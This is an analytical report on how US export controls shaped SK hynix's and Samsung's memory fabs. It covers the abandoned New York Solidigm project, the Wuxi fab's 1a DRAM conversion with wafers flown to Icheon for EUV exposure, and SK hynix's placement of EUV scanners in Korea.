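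SK hynix has a stronger argument on fairness, because it finished the building when US policy towards Korean fabs in China was much more permissive. BIS's stated policy made no allowance for investments companies had begun under the earlier rules.

In a meeting in late October, Kessler repeated that the US did not want more American tools going to China to upgrade or expand production, according to AsiaOne's source. But his department had not formally refused the licence. Solidigm's executives had met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August and had drafted several versions of the applications with the department's help. At the first meeting, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler had seemed excited about a new American factory and eager to reach an agreement.

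The administration wanted foreign chipmakers to build in the United States and also wanted to limit what they could do in China, goals that were hard to reconcile in this case. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, thought only the White House could settle the matter. Besides approval from Commerce, SK hynix would have needed the Treasury to waive separate restrictions on investment in China. Treasury officials told the company they would wait to see what Commerce did.

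The matter was still unsettled on 4 December 2026, when Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reported that Solidigm had abandoned the New York project. A spokesperson for Governor Kathy Hochul confirmed this. China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026) cites county officials as saying that Solidigm also ended its option to lease the land at Marcy. The company said only that it was looking at possible sites around the world and had decided nothing.

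Hochul's spokesperson blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment. The delay surely contributed, as the company had made the project depend on the licences. But it was not the only cause, and Hochul had reason to blame Washington after losing a $45 billion project. One of Reuters' sources also pointed to a slowdown in the NAND market. Prices fell across all product lines in November, and the research firm TrendForce expected supply to exceed demand in 2027. SK hynix had already shelved a plan to list Solidigm on the stock market, which might have raised some of the money. Anthony Picente, the executive of the county that includes Marcy, also cited a federal tax credit that was due to expire at the end of the year.

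Weaker prices also reduce what SK hynix would gain from filling Mod B, so the company may press less hard for the licences than it did in October. When Reuters reported the end of the New York plan, the Commerce Department had still not granted the licences, and no outlet had reported a formal refusal.

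## Making EUV-generation DRAM in Wuxi with the machines in Korea

SK hynix finished upgrading Wuxi at about the time its open-ended US permission ran out, so the policy against upgrades came too late to stop it. In early 2023, though, the factory had seemed to be shifting to older technology. TrendForce's *SK Hynix to Expand Wuxi Fab Legacy Production Capacity* (2023) reported that the company had dropped a plan to move Wuxi's main production from 1y to 1z and was instead making more DRAM on an old 21 nm process, mostly low-capacity DDR3 and DDR4 chips for consumer goods. It also cut monthly wafer starts by about 30% in the second quarter.

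TrendForce blamed the US controls for the change of process. SK hynix still had its one-year authorization at the time, but it couldn't be sure of a renewal, and a 21 nm process was safely above the 18 nm threshold in the 2022 rules. Weak demand explains the cut in wafers well enough, but it poorly explains making more consumer DRAM, whose price TrendForce expected to fall by 10–15% that quarter. Uncertainty about the licence therefore probably affected the choice of process.

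### The conversion to 1a

By January 2024 SK hynix had both an open-ended permission and its first quarterly operating profit in a year. On an earnings call on 25 January, its chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, said Wuxi would move to 1a and "eventually enable mass production of products such as DDR5 and LPDDR5" (LPDDR5 is the version for phones). Daum's copy of the Korea Herald's *SK hynix posts surprise Q4 profit, signaling chip recovery* (2024) quotes him as saying the aim was to extend the fab's useful life and that the company would invest for value rather than capacity. According to BNN Bloomberg's (2024) more cautious account of the call, SK hynix was only "considering" these products for Wuxi.

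ETNews reported on 14 January 2026 that the conversion was complete, in an article that SemiWiki carries in English. It said Wuxi could process 180,000 to 190,000 wafers a month and that 1a filled about 90% of that capacity. ETNews attributed the figures to the industry rather than to SK hynix. SemiMedia published the same numbers a week later, but it probably took them from ETNews, so they don't count as independent confirmation.

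The reports disagree about which generation of DRAM Wuxi made before 1a. ETNews describes a move from 1z. Daum's copy of the Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix swings to profit, remains cautious on facilities investment* says the fab was making the second generation, 1y, in January 2024. The Korea Herald describes its chips as one or two generations behind 1a, meaning 1z and 1y, and the Seoul Economic Daily also names both.

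The fab most likely ran mainly 1y, with some 1z and the old 21 nm lines, and part of it probably skipped a generation. This mix is compatible with TrendForce's 2023 account, because SK hynix could give up on making 1z the main process and still make some of it. ETNews may have named only the newest process, or SK hynix may have moved more lines to 1z during 2024.

SK hynix did some of the work with machines it already owned. TrendForce's *Memory Giants’ China Investments Soar in 2025* (2026) puts investment in Wuxi at 581 billion won in 2025, about double the 287.3 billion won in 2024. It also cites a JoongAng Ilbo report that the company sent equipment from its Korean plants to China and moved ageing equipment back. About 90% of the year's equipment transactions at its Chinese plants involved Wuxi. The VEU permission covered American machines like these.

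### What happens to a wafer

A plan to work around the missing scanners had leaked nine days before Kim's announcement. TrendForce's *Increasing HBM Capacity to Sustain Market Share* (2024) cites a Seoul Economic Daily report that SK hynix would do part of the 1a process in Wuxi, send the wafers to Icheon for the EUV step and return them to Wuxi to be finished. The company said it could not confirm specific plans for the factory. Two years later, ETNews described this division of work as the method in use.

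The position of the EUV pattern, in the capacitor pads and the lowest main wiring layer, indicates roughly when the wafer travels. The sequence is probably as follows:

1. Wuxi starts with a blank wafer and builds the transistors and the lines that address the cells, using DUV and multiple patterning.
2. Staff seal the part-finished wafers in carriers and send them to Korea.
3. Icheon inspects the wafers and prints the EUV pattern, aligned to the patterns already on them. It probably etches the pattern too, since developed film is delicate and a poor thing to put on an aeroplane.
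4. Wuxi receives the wafers back, builds the capacitors and the remaining wiring, and finishes the chips.

SK hynix did something similar after a fire at Wuxi in 2013. DiskMFR's *Tech Giants’ New Tactic*, a vendor's blog post that relays the news site TechNews, says the fire halved the fab's capacity to 65,000 wafers a month. The company flew part-finished wafers to Icheon for the steps the damaged lines could not perform, then flew them back. Production recovered in two and a half months, rather than the six months to a year the industry had expected. Unlike that short emergency measure, the 1a arrangement has to work every day.

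SK hynix does not publish its shipments, but ETNews's figures can be used to illustrate their possible scale. If Wuxi ran at full capacity, 90% of its wafers would be 162,000 to 171,000 a month, and all of these would need EUV processing in Korea. A standard carrier holds 25 wafers, so SK hynix would ship about 6,500 to 6,800 carriers a month in each direction, or around 220 a day. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, so a day's wafers would weigh about 700 kg, and the freight should be manageable even with packaging.

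The time and handling probably cost more. If a round trip took a week, nearly 40,000 part-finished wafers would be away from Wuxi at any moment, with SK hynix's money tied up in them. Each trip takes the wafers out of the cleanroom and exposes them to vibration and possible contamination, so the fab has to inspect them again. Alignment also gets harder, because every scanner distorts the image slightly in its own way and engineers have to match an EUV machine in Icheon to DUV machines in another country.

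SK hynix evidently decided that the product was worth the trouble. The gain in chips per wafer over 1y should be larger than the 25% SK hynix expected over 1z. Moving to DDR5 also gave Wuxi a product with a longer future than DDR4.

### Why it gets harder after 1a

The arrangement depends on 1a using very little EUV. TweakTown's *SK hynix ramps 1c DRAM to 6 EUV layers*, which relays ZDNet Korea, gives one EUV layer for 1a (the fourth generation, which it misprints as "1c" at one point), four for 1b and five or more for 1c. TechInsights found EUV in two places in 1a, the pads inside the memory array and the wiring around it. That is consistent with a single layer if one mask prints both, which is likely because DRAM makers often form the two together.

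The count for 1c is less exact, but five is a safe minimum. TweakTown's article says "5 or more" in one sentence, quotes the SK hynix engineer Park Eui-sang as saying "more than 5" in another, and says six in its headline. DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix expands EUV in 1c DRAM* also says "more than five". The discrepancy between "5 or more" and "more than 5" may come from translation, since the usual Korean expression, *isang*, includes the number itself.

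More EUV layers mean more trips, because many steps of etching, deposition and DUV printing may come between one EUV layer and the next. With four separate EUV layers, SK hynix could fly each 1b wafer to Korea four times, or it could also do the steps between those layers in Icheon. Four trips of a week each would add a month to production, and losing 1% of wafers on each trip would mean losing almost 4% in total. Doing the intermediate steps in Icheon would reduce the number of flights, but it would take up Korean cleanroom space and leave less work for Wuxi.

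Demand for scanner time also grows. The table applies the layer counts to Wuxi's 162,000 to 171,000 wafers, with each scanner assumed to expose 136 wafers an hour, the 2020 figure, and to run 80% of the time.

| Generation | EUV layers | EUV exposures a month | Scanners needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1 | 162,000–171,000 | about 2 |
| 1b | 4 | 648,000–684,000 | 8 to 9 |
| 1c | 5 or more | at least 810,000–855,000 | at least 10 to 11 |

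These rough numbers suggest that 1a production at Wuxi takes up the time of only two or three machines in Korea, though newer scanners are faster. SK hynix would have needed those machines wherever it put them, so the extra cost comes from flying the wafers back and forth. According to DiskMFR's post, SK hynix could accept the added cost because 1a needs only a single EUV exposure. A DUV-only process like Micron's would have avoided the flights.

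Wuxi will probably stay on 1a for some time, because a move to 1b would multiply the number of trips to Korea and conflict with the US policy against upgrades.

### What the exclusion changed

No EUV machine went to Wuxi, as US officials wanted in 2021, but the factory now finishes DRAM that depends on EUV. The EUV exception in the 2023 permission covered equipment and related items, not part-finished wafers, which is presumably why SK hynix could send them to Icheon and back.

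This arrangement weakens the security case for the exclusion only a little. Engineers in Wuxi can study a pattern that an EUV scanner has printed, but so can anyone who buys a memory module and takes a chip apart, as TechInsights did. The Wuxi engineers can't study the scanner's mirrors or light source, and they get no practice running it. The arrangement also makes the factory less useful to anyone who might seize it. Without Icheon, a new operator could not complete any wafers of SK hynix's 1a design, although it could still make older DRAM with the DUV machines.

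The exclusion also delayed Wuxi, though it is hard to tell by how much. Icheon began mass production of 1a in July 2021, and Wuxi completed its conversion about four and a half years later. Those dates exaggerate the gap because they compare the start of production at one site with the end of a conversion at another. The memory slump of 2023 and the uncertainty about ordinary equipment also caused some of the delay.

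By 2026 the Korean fabs were moving to a newer process, 1c. TrendForce's *SK hynix 1c DRAM Reportedly to Overtake 1b as Main Process* (2026), citing Chosun Biz, puts 1c at about 13% of SK hynix's production in the second quarter. Chosun Biz's sources expected 1c to reach 35% in the first quarter of 2027, with 1b at about 33%. That would leave about 32% for 1a and older processes, which is close to Wuxi's share of the company's DRAM. If the forecast is right, the Korean fabs will soon make almost only 1b and 1c, and Wuxi will make most of the 1a and older DRAM.

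Wuxi is still important to SK hynix. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Double DRAM Capacity to 1M Monthly Wafers* (2026), citing The Elec, reports that Wuxi accounts for around 200,000 of the company's 550,000 wafers a month, or 36%. That is slightly more than ETNews's figure, perhaps because of rounding. Wuxi's share was about half in 2021. SK hynix plans to reach roughly a million wafers a month by 2030 or 2031, almost entirely by building in Korea. If Wuxi stays the same size, its share will fall to about a fifth.

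### Samsung's factory in Xi'an

Samsung had much less to lose from the EUV exclusion. Its Xi'an fab makes NAND flash, and NAND makers fit more memory on a chip mainly by stacking more layers of cells. This requires machines that deposit many thin films and etch deep, narrow holes through them. American companies supply many of those machines, so the general equipment rules of October 2022 mattered far more to Xi'an than the loss of EUV. Xi'an's existing 128-layer product was just within the scope of those rules.

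TrendForce, citing the Seoul Economic Daily, reported in March 2026 that Samsung planned to upgrade its Xi'an factory from 128-layer to 236-layer NAND. Samsung had largely avoided major investments there from 2020 to 2023, then spent 465.4 billion won in 2025, two-thirds more than in 2024. It planned to make 400-layer NAND in Korea in 2026.

Xi'an is therefore also behind Samsung's Korean fabs, although its process doesn't use EUV. Samsung's pause began well before the 2022 rules, so US equipment controls can't fully explain that gap either. Companies have ordinary reasons to start a new process near their development engineers and move it abroad later. Some of Wuxi's lag behind Icheon would probably have existed even if both had EUV machines.

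### Where SK hynix put its EUV machines

SK hynix has kept adding EUV machines at M16 in Icheon. In September 2025 it announced that it had installed ASML's first High-NA EUV model for volume production there (TrendForce, 2025). High-NA machines have a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33, which at the same k₁ cuts the smallest half-pitch from about 13 nm to about 8 nm. The company aims to mass-produce DRAM with High-NA by 2028, according to Choi (2026) in *SK hynix*.

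Most of SK hynix's next EUV machines will go to new fabs. TechInsights' *SK Hynix's $8 Billion Bet* (2026) calls the company's March 2026 order from ASML the largest single EUV order any company has disclosed. The order is worth about twenty times what SK hynix invested in Wuxi in 2025. ASML is to deliver the machines by the end of 2027, and TechInsights lists Yongin and M15X, a new fab in Cheongju, among their destinations. The Elec expected M15X to open in the second half of 2026 at 40,000 wafers a month and to double that in 2027. SK hynix has moved up the opening of Yongin's first cleanroom from May 2027 to February 2027. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Starts Yongin Y1 Equipment Orders* (2026) says the Yongin fab will focus on 1c DRAM.

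SK hynix is also converting its existing Korean lines quickly. SMM's *SK Hynix Triples EUV Investment for 1c DRAM* reports a plan to have about 190,000 wafers a month on 1c by the end of 2026, which it describes as more than half of the company's DRAM capacity. That is about 35% of the company's total of 550,000 wafers but 54% of the roughly 350,000 it can process outside Wuxi, so "more than half" probably refers to Korea.

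Some observers attribute the Korean expansion to export controls. Fan and Li, in *SK Hynix retreats from China, pivots to homegrown DRAM growth*, name US controls and geopolitical tension as causes of a wider reshuffling of memory production. TrendForce wrote in 2023 that SK hynix's long-term strategy was to shift its expansion back to Korea. "Retreats" is too strong a word for Wuxi, where SK hynix doubled its investment in the year Fan and Li's article appeared. TrendForce's *SK hynix’s Chongqing Sale Plan Signals a Global Production Reset* (2026) reports that SK hynix was considering selling a stake in its Chongqing packaging plant but had not made a decision.

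Demand for AI memory is a better explanation for the size and speed of the expansion. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips, and SK hynix makes its newest HBM from 1b and 1c. SK hynix gave "soaring demand for HBM" as its reason for investing more than 20 trillion won in M15X. *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company brought its Yongin timeline forward by 12 years and warned that even this would not meet the demand it expected. A company might prefer to cite demand rather than politics in public, but SK hynix's main rival, Samsung, is also speeding up its DRAM expansion in Korea, even though it has no DRAM fab in China to move away from.

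The controls have had more influence on where SK hynix could put the machines. The company chose Korea for its first EUV fab and signed its first large ASML contract before anyone reported the US objection, so it would probably have kept most of its machines in Korea anyway. Without the controls, it might have sent Wuxi the two or three machines that 1a needs there, and perhaps eight or nine for a later move to 1b.
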